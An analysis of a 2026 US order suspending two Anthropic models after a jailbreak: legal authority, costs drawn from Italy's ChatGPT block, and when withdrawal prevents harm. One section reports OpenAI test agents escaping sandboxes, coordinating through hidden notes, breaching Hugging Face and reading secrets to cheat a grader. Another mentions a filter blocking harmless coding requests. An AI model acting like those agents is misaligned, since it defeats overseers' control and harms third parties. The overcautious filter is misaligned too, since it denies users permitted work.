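Defenders of the order can point to the 2018 Act, in which Congress called for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction" (U.S. Code). That supports reading "release" with modern services in mind. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export attorney's argument that, if a jailbreak might give foreign persons cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger would mainly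 have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Critics reply that Commerce stretched several rules in the same letter by treating a model as a controlled item, treating use of the model as an export, and applying a rule about certain countries to the whole world. They also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress on June 30. Mayer Brown's lawyers reason that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it.

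The bill is some evidence that the government lacked this power, but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Even if the bill had passed, BIS would still have needed grounds for controlling these two models in the June order and for requiring a licence for every foreign person.

R Street also argues that the order contradicted the president's June 2 executive order, which ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. This argument is stronger on policy than on law, because an executive order does not cancel a power Congress has granted.

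Under the published rules, the critics have the better argument about access. The government would have a stronger case for controlling the model's weights or a defined class of dangerous outputs, but a letter limited to either would not have required Anthropic to cut off most of its users.

### Questions from Congress and the Legion lawsuit

The four House members raised several of these gaps in the June 18 letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked Lutnick to name every legal authority he relied on and to give the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, why the department thought it could skip it. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, who would decide, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. They offered to hear the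 answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

The court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, whom the order covered directly. On June 23 the company sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order and saying it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case.

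MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law. Legion also argued that the model and its replies were informational materials, which IEEPA protects.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, before a judge could consider any of this, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". When Lutnick lifted the controls, he attributed the change to a new evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export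 restrictions*. He did not concede Legion's point, so Commerce could use the same theory again, and another short suspension might also end before a court ruled on it.

### Could another law have done the job?

Just Security suggests that Commerce may have had little choice but to send private letters, given the administration's reluctance to regulate AI safety more broadly. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to another option within export law, a temporary category on the control list (0Y521) that BIS could use to publish a control on all models above some technical threshold. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models. But a listing would not settle whether access to a model is an export.

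Another rule, § 744.6, avoids that question. It restricts what Americans may do to help certain foreign weapons programmes, even if they export nothing. Under the 2009 cloud opinion, a provider could break this rule by knowingly assisting a missile programme, even though its service was otherwise outside the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the rule to support for certain military-intelligence users. The rule could therefore have supported an order to keep a hosted model from Chinese military intelligence, but it would have been a poor basis for cutting off a Canadian software developer, let alone an American one.

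IEEPA reaches further in some ways. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses this power to bar Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. The government could probably also use it to cut off a named Chinese laboratory, or a whole country, from a hosted model without proving that anything had been exported. The power would not cover an American company's dealings with American users in which no foreigner had an interest.

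According to Harvard Law Review, another emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873 on foreign threats to information technology, is a poor fit. That order was aimed at imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries.

IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials, the Berman Amendment, which stops the government from using the law to restrict the exchange of things like books and films. It is uncertain whether a chatbot's replies qualify. They are information, but the Treasury applies the exception to works that already exist, and a model writes each reply on request. Section 4817 bars the Commerce Secretary from controlling any technology that IEEPA's exceptions describe, so Harvard Law Review is not quite right to present the exception as a limit that export-control law lacks. If Legion was right about informational materials, one of Lutnick's two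 legal grounds would fail as well.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a weaker candidate because Congress designed it to secure supplies. It lets the president make companies put defence contracts first, and direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. Officials could use it to obtain computing power from Anthropic, or to make the company prioritise repairs to government software. Government lawyers might argue that directing a service towards defence includes keeping it from the public. But the Act restricts presidents' control over the general distribution of materials in the civilian market to cases of shortage, and a finding that a product is dangerous does not establish a shortage. The Act is more useful for getting information. In 2023 President Biden used it to order developers of the most powerful models to submit reports, but President Trump revoked that order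 in January 2025.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in US law to a general shutdown power. If the president proclaims that the country is at war or under threat of war, the government may close facilities for wire communication. For radio stations, a national emergency is enough. Such an order could cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and the government would not have to show that an export had taken place. It would have to argue that a data centre running an AI model is a facility for wire communication, which is far from obvious under a law written in the age of the telegraph. A jailbreak report would also be weak grounds for proclaiming a threat of war. Because the power applies to facilities, closing a data centre could take down every other service that ran there, whereas the June order left Anthropic's older models online.

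## What does a sudden withdrawal cost users and innovation?

Withdrawing a model can harm users and innovation in four ways. Customers can't use the model while it is off, and they spend time and money moving to another. Companies may become more wary of launching powerful models or building products on them. Customers abroad may also lose trust in providers that another country's government can switch off. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the total harm from the June 2026 order. The best measurements come from Italy, which lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023.

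### Who lost service in June 2026

Fable 5 was sold through Anthropic's own API, the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Claude Marketplaces, a website that follows Claude products. On June 12 GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot and told users that Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models still worked. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", presumably meaning everyone who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on it in that time, and the same order a year after launch would probably have done far more damage.

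Most customers therefore lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model. On the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic reported a score of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, so the older model failed over 50% more tasks than Fable 5. The gap probably matters most on long jobs. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to update a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Losing the model on June 12 would have been a real problem for a company halfway through such a job, but would hardly have affected someone who wanted help with an email.

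Later spending figures suggest that most business use didn't depend on Fable 5. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) reports data that the financial technology company Ramp collected from 70,000 businesses. In August, a month after the model's return, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the cheaper Opus 4.8. The main reason businesses gave was price, though some may also have avoided the model for fear of another shutdown. But if businesses chose to do most of their work without Fable 5 in August, losing it for less than three weeks in June probably did little harm to most of them.

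Cybersecurity professionals were among the loudest critics of the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of the security chiefs of Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) soon put the number at nearly 150. The letter argued that defenders need AI to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers do. It also argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, which implies that the order took a tool from defenders without stopping attackers.

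But the letter also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same code review that had alarmed officials. If so, defenders could have used those models instead, and losing Fable 5 did them little harm. Zack Korman, a cofounder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

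The few partners with Mythos 5 lost more, because it had fewer safeguards restricting their work. Even they could presumably fall back on the April preview, which the order did not name.

### Developers during Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's order, like the American one, was narrower than the shutdown that followed. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after finding a bug that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The Italian data protection authority then told the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. On March 31 OpenAI responded by blocking Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

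Italy's block of ChatGPT surprised almost everyone, and neighbouring countries kept access. Researchers could therefore compare how outcomes changed in Italy and elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If nothing else affected Italy alone during those days, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of software on a given day fell by about half for two business days after ChatGPT was withdrawn in Italy. However, publishing a new version is rare (about 2.4% of these users did so on an average day), and broader measures of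 output showed no significant change.

The same economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. It found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. Users in Italy became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or request that developers work through), though closing one was also uncommon on any given day.

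Italian GitHub users with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treated as less experienced, did better without ChatGPT. These users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain shrank later in the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time because they couldn't recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers, but accept that it may instead have been distracting them.

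A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It covered 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity (new projects, saved changes and proposed changes) by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%. Beginners had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

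Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to time. Software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a study of a few days can miss most of the effect. Their longer study is a better guide to a withdrawal that lasts weeks, as the one in June did, while the shorter study is more useful for estimating the effect in the first days. Both studies count only public work on GitHub. They also average the effect over everyone in their samples, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so the loss for regular users was probably larger.

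Many Italians also found ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated that Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which help people reach blocked sites anonymously, was about 9% higher over the week. Many companies forbid these tools on work computers, so office staff may have lost more than freelancers.

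### Share prices and analysts in Italy

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for the cost in share prices. The economists ranked firms by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or help with, then matched Italian firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During Italy's ChatGPT block, the more exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. In a simpler comparison, a portfolio that bought shares in exposed Italian industries and bet against the rest lost 5.5%. Smaller and newer firms suffered most. The economists ran the same test on an earlier downgrade of Italy's credit outlook and found no similar pattern, which makes it less likely that exposed firms' shares simply react more to bad news about the country.

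Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in Italy's stock market as a whole, so these figures do not mean that it lost 9% of its value. The researchers suggest that large listed firms may even have gained a little if the block held back smaller rivals.

The drop also looks too big to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot, particularly in 2023, when few firms can have depended on one. Investors expected ChatGPT to return, yet the exposed firms' shares had not recovered two months after it did. Bertomeu and colleagues think the block may have made investors less confident in these firms' long-run prospects because of uncertainty about privacy rules. If so, the fall mostly reflects fear of future regulation. Unrelated problems that the matching did not account for may also have contributed.

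A later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, has a cleaner comparison. It compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy used less AI and published fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, they were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast and issued forecasts 29% less often. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that the market had become less efficient.

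### How far the Italian results apply now

Italy's experience may understate the cost of a worldwide withdrawal. Users couldn't get around the June 2026 withdrawal with a VPN, because Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere. People also rely on AI for much more than they did in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and most people typed questions into a website. Companies now connect models to their sales systems and code, and let AI agents work through long tasks without supervision.

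But Italians lost their main chatbot, whereas Anthropic's customers kept a slightly older model from the same company. Italian programmers still had GitHub Copilot, which then mostly completed lines of code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard among the alternatives, but Google did not launch Bard in the European Union until that July. A suspension today that left no good substitute would therefore probably do more harm than Italy's block did, and one that removed only the newest model could do less.

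Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia did so at the start of February, after Musk's social network X, which hosts the chatbot, promised stronger safeguards. Indonesia made the return conditional and reserved the right to block Grok again. Researchers could study these blocks in the same way as Italy's, but many rivals to Grok stayed available, so the effect on work may be too small to detect.

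### Switching, fallback models and notice

A person using a chatbot can switch models in seconds, but a company whose software calls a model automatically first has to find every program that calls it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's business clients, warns that some tools adopt the newest model automatically. A company could therefore have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Other programs might have reached it under another name or through a supplier's product.

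The company then has to decide whether the replacement is good enough and whether its use is allowed. Greenberg Traurig advises checking promises to customers, data-handling limits, testing requirements and industry rules before sending work to another model. A bank that has spent months testing one model for a regulated task may not be able to switch to another overnight, even if the other is just as good.

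Supporters of a strong suspension power can fairly reply that companies should plan for losing access to a model anyway, since hosted models go down for ordinary reasons. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-hour fault on July 16. At its worst, about 31% of requests to the model failed, but Copilot users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose one.

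Providers also retire models regularly. On July 31, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would drop six models from Copilot, and named a replacement for each. It let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companies that handle these retirements well have already done much of the work that a suspension would require. A sensible continuity plan would include:

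- a list of every program, including suppliers' products, that uses a frontier model;
- a second model, preferably from another company, that staff have already tested on the same work;
- a way to switch over without rewriting the software;
- a record of when access ended and which model took over.

This preparation costs money, and a large firm can afford it more easily than a start-up. It also works only if the order doesn't cover the second model. The June order named two models, so Opus 4.8 was an easy fallback. An order that covered every model above a certain level of ability could remove the fallback too, even one from a different company.

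Advance notice is harder to give when an order is urgent. A month's warning would give customers time to test a replacement, but an attacker could use the fault during that month. Notice makes more sense when the harm builds slowly, or when the government can block the dangerous use at once and phase out the rest.

A government can at least tell customers how long a suspension may last. In June, customers had no date for the model's return, and a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office asked Commerce when it would decide whether to restore public access. A company will probably pause its work if it expects to wait three days, but will rebuild it on another model if it expects to wait three months. If it doesn't know how long the wait will be, it may pay for both the pause and the rebuild.

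### The deterrent to launching and building

Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The signatories worried that AI companies would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid being the next target. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had read Amazon's report, said that any fix would make Fable 5 less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old ones did. This harm to users continued after the model came back, so counting the days offline would not capture it.

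Companies kept launching models after the order, though. By the end of July GitHub was recommending Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, apparently newer than anything Anthropic had on sale when the order arrived. The order may have affected how companies launch models more than whether they do, as OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 suggests. This evidence can't show that the deterrent was small, because no one can observe the models or features that a company quietly decided not to build.

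The shutdown could also have put off investors. Bove warned in July that the risk of another shutdown could hang over Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. That effect would be hard to measure, because a share price also reflects a company's growth, costs and competitors.

The deterrent may be stronger for small companies that build on other people's models. Legion LegalTech claimed lasting harm to its business in its lawsuit, though no court tested the claim. The claim fits the Italian finding that investors lowered their valuations of smaller and newer firms most, although those firms did not necessarily sell AI products. A start-up with one main product has less to fall back on than Amazon or Microsoft, and its customers may ask what happens if the model it uses is withdrawn. If the product would stop working, some of them will buy from a bigger company.

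### Lost trust abroad

Foreign customers had a particular reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them and Commerce eased it for US institutions first.

The R Street Institute argues that Washington showed it could cut off American models at any time, without giving its reasons in advance or proving them later. It says this gives other countries a strong reason to develop their own AI or find other partners. It also says this conflicts with the administration's plan to sell American AI around the world, since buyers want a supplier they can depend on.

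This is a prediction made within days of the shutdown by a think tank that opposed the order. Cancelled contracts, a fall in American companies' share of foreign sales, or new rules against buying American models would be better evidence. Even those would be hard to interpret, because many governments wanted their own AI before June 2026, and customers also switch for lower prices.

Still, the argument is plausible, and the usual remedies do less to answer it. A French company that keeps a second American model as a backup is still exposed to the same government. It could get more protection from a European provider, or from an open-weight model run on its own computers, which no government can switch off remotely. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Frequent suspensions could therefore move foreign users from American models to Chinese ones, which Washington can't withdraw,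 although some would have moved anyway to save money.

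## When does withdrawing a model prevent harm, and when is it too late?

Withdrawing a model has to prevent enough harm to justify these costs. It can do so only if someone notices the danger before it has done great harm, the provider still controls every copy of the model, and people who would misuse it have no equal substitute. In June 2026 Anthropic still controlled Fable 5, as far as anyone knows, but the company's comparison tests suggest that attackers had plenty of substitutes for what Amazon had demonstrated.

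### Noticing the danger

Hosting a model helps its provider find faults quickly, because every request passes through the provider's servers. OpenAI could see that its GPT-4o update was too flattering two days after it finished rolling it out. Outsiders can find faults quickly too. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

Someone also has to judge how serious the danger is, and officials and Anthropic could not agree on that in June. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people can find it. A high score on all four would be a good reason to cut off access at once. If a jailbreak is easy to find but adds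 nothing to existing tools, developers could probably keep the model available until they have a better filter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest summary.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need on release. It ran them as agents in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that was about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

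Agents that were stuck on these tasks found they could leave notes for one another in a shared tool for installing software. Flaws in the same tool gave them a way onto the internet. They pooled their discoveries and started looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, using login details exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They ran their code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also got into OpenAI's network, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

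OpenAI says the agents broke in to cheat on the test. Most already had the answer, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

An order to stop offering a model to the public would not have prevented any of this. The main model had no public users. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but suspending public access to it would have left OpenAI's staff free to keep testing it. The public version was also safer, because OpenAI had not applied all of its public safeguards in the test. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software in place, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

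A government order would also have come too late. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without naming OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the worst of the intrusion, and no official could have known which company to call before then.

Yet people at OpenAI had seen several warning signs. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the shared tool out of service. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault.

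Licensing at release would not have helped either, because the tests came before it. A licensing regulator might even require tests like these to learn what a model can do without its safeguards. The danger comes from running the model at all, so the rules that could reduce it apply inside the company. OpenAI has adopted some of these. It is building more isolated sandboxes, and it now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

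OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after studying exactly what to look for. Still, even a few hours' warning would have been more useful than an order a week later. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a company loses control of a model, but officials would first have to know that the company had lost control.

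In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Harms that build slowly and harms done once

Some harms grow with every day a model stays online. The flattering version of GPT-4o gave people bad advice for as long as they kept talking to it, and a chatbot that helps swindlers write messages does harm for as long as they can use it. Withdrawing such a model works well even if it happens late, because most of the harm may not have happened yet.

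Other harms happen once, and withdrawing the model afterwards can't undo them. If a model explains how to exploit a flaw in a program, the attacker can save the explanation and pass it on. If an attacker uses a model to steal a database, switching off the model doesn't bring the data back. Withdrawal can still stop the next attacker from getting the same help, and it gives the provider time to work on a fix.

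The June order had both models offline the day after the White House heard about Amazon's finding, which is very fast for a government. But between July 11 and July 12, OpenAI's agents went from running their first code on a Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of its servers. Officials acting as fast as they did in June would probably have been too late, even if they had known about the attack from its first hour.

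How long a leaked method stays dangerous depends on whether anyone can make it useless. Software companies can repair the flaw that a hacking method exploits, which protects users who install the repair from everyone who knows the method, whichever model it came from. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in its core in a month. But Horne worried that many organisations had tolerated old flaws for far too long.

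No similar update can protect against instructions for making a biological weapon, so safeguards have to stop the model from giving them. Testing those safeguards before release is more useful than a quick shutdown afterwards.

### Open and stolen weights

A developer may have only a short time in which it can still withdraw a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so it had about eleven days in which it could have withdrawn the model for everyone. British and American government testers published their first findings on the model's hacking abilities on July 23, near the end of that period, but neither government had an obvious way to make a Chinese company delay the release.

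The US government does not generally want to stop developers from publishing model weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in the same week that it accused Moonshot of copying an American model.

If a thief copied a hosted model's weights, a suspension order would cut off the paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. The thief would need a lot of computing power to run a frontier model, so a government could try to find and shut down the machines running it, particularly if the thief rented them from a cloud company. That would be much harder if the thief worked for a foreign state with its own data centres.

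OpenAI's summary of the July incident does not report a theft of weights. But the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, and the company has since tightened access to its weights. A provider has to restrict that access before anyone breaks in.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a "student" model on its answers, a method called distillation. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1, translated them and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Once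 the researchers had the examples, withdrawing o1 would not have affected the student.

A rival that distills a leading model can copy selected skills but not the model's full range of abilities, and it still needs advanced chips. Withdrawing the model after distillation therefore still denies the rival some of those abilities, though fewer than an earlier withdrawal would have.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Moonshot had used millions of queries to 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

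The companies allegedly hid their activity by opening fraudulent accounts and sending requests through resellers that removed identifying details. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that when a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. If so, banning accounts slows distillation but doesn't end it. Withdrawing the model would end it but would also cut off every honest customer.

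China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and it threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It had made a similar argument about Kimi K3 in July, when it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to CSET's summary, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance". None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

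The Chinese side is right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, has said that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open AI development. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, so the conduct the agencies describe would break the companies' terms. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

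The claim about Fable 5 is harder to assess. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee mocked it by pointing out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15. Two weeks is too short to train a new frontier model, but Fable 5 had also been available from June 9 to June 12, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training, as the Shanghai researchers did with a finished model. The dates leave room for some distillation, though not for building Kimi K3 mainly out of Fable 5. Several AI experts complained in July that officials had shown no evidence. The September advisory was more specific, but the account records that could settle the matter belong to the American companies.

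It is also unclear how much distillation has helped China overall. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Withdrawing a model cannot undo copying that has already happened. If Moonshot was collecting Fable 5's answers in June, the shutdown interrupted it for less than three weeks and left it with whatever it already had. Anthropic described the same problem after it had earlier detected and stepped in against Chinese laboratories that were distilling its models. It told Fox News that their gains were already "substantial", although it could not measure them precisely.

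Providers can act sooner by limiting bulk use, checking who large customers are and warning one another about suspicious accounts. The three agencies also suggested secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know why. That could be a serious problem for a hospital or a bank, so limits that customers can see and appeal seem safer.

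### Substitutes for a withdrawn model

If attackers can do the same thing with another model, withdrawing the first one prevents very little. The most important alternatives are open-weight models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that DeepSeek's technical report on its open-weight model V4 put it about three to six months behind the frontier. That is an overall estimate, however, and the gap varies widely between tasks.

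In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two institutes run by the British and American governments asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

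The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results apply more to small, badly protected companies than to a well-guarded bank.

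In July, withdrawing the best American models could still have kept many people from carrying out the hardest kinds of attack, but it would have done much less to prevent simple ones. The practical gap between those models and Kimi K3 was also smaller than the scores indicate, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The advantage is also temporary, and if open-weight models catch up in a few months, suspending the American models for longer would achieve little unless defenders use the time to repair their systems.

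By November, attackers were widely using cheaper tools. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to hacking software that attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

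Suspending the newest frontier model would have done little against attackers who used open-weight models. The resellers, however, may be passing on access to hosted models, which a provider can cut off if it traces the accounts. Repairing known flaws would work against both groups.

Defenders benefit from substitutes too. Hugging Face responded to the July break-in with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Many developers would have found the switch easy because they already used Chinese models. At one point that month, Chinese companies made all five of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies (Fortune, 2026).

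### Which harms withdrawal can prevent

The table assumes that a government or company can withdraw a hosted model within a day or two of learning about a danger.

| Type of harm | Does withdrawal help? | What acts early enough where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice or flattery that affects users over weeks | Yes, even if it comes late | Withdrawal is usually early enough |
| Repeated misuse of a hosted model, such as fraud | Yes, until the people responsible move to another model | Filters, and bans on the accounts involved |
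| A leaked method for exploiting a software flaw | Only against people who do not have the method yet | Safeguards that testers have checked before release; then a repair of the flaw |
| Leaked instructions for a biological weapon | Only against people who do not have them yet | Safeguards that testers have checked before release |
| A completed cyberattack | Only against the next attack | Repairs to known flaws, and monitoring that blocks an attack in progress |
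| Distillation by a rival | Partly; the rival keeps the answers it has collected | Customer checks and limits on bulk use from the day of release |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | No | A decision before the developer publishes the weights, such as licensing or release in stages |
| Misuse of stolen weights | No | Security rules that apply as soon as the weights exist |
| Attacks for which a cheap open-weight model is good enough | Hardly at all | Repairs to known flaws and other basic security |
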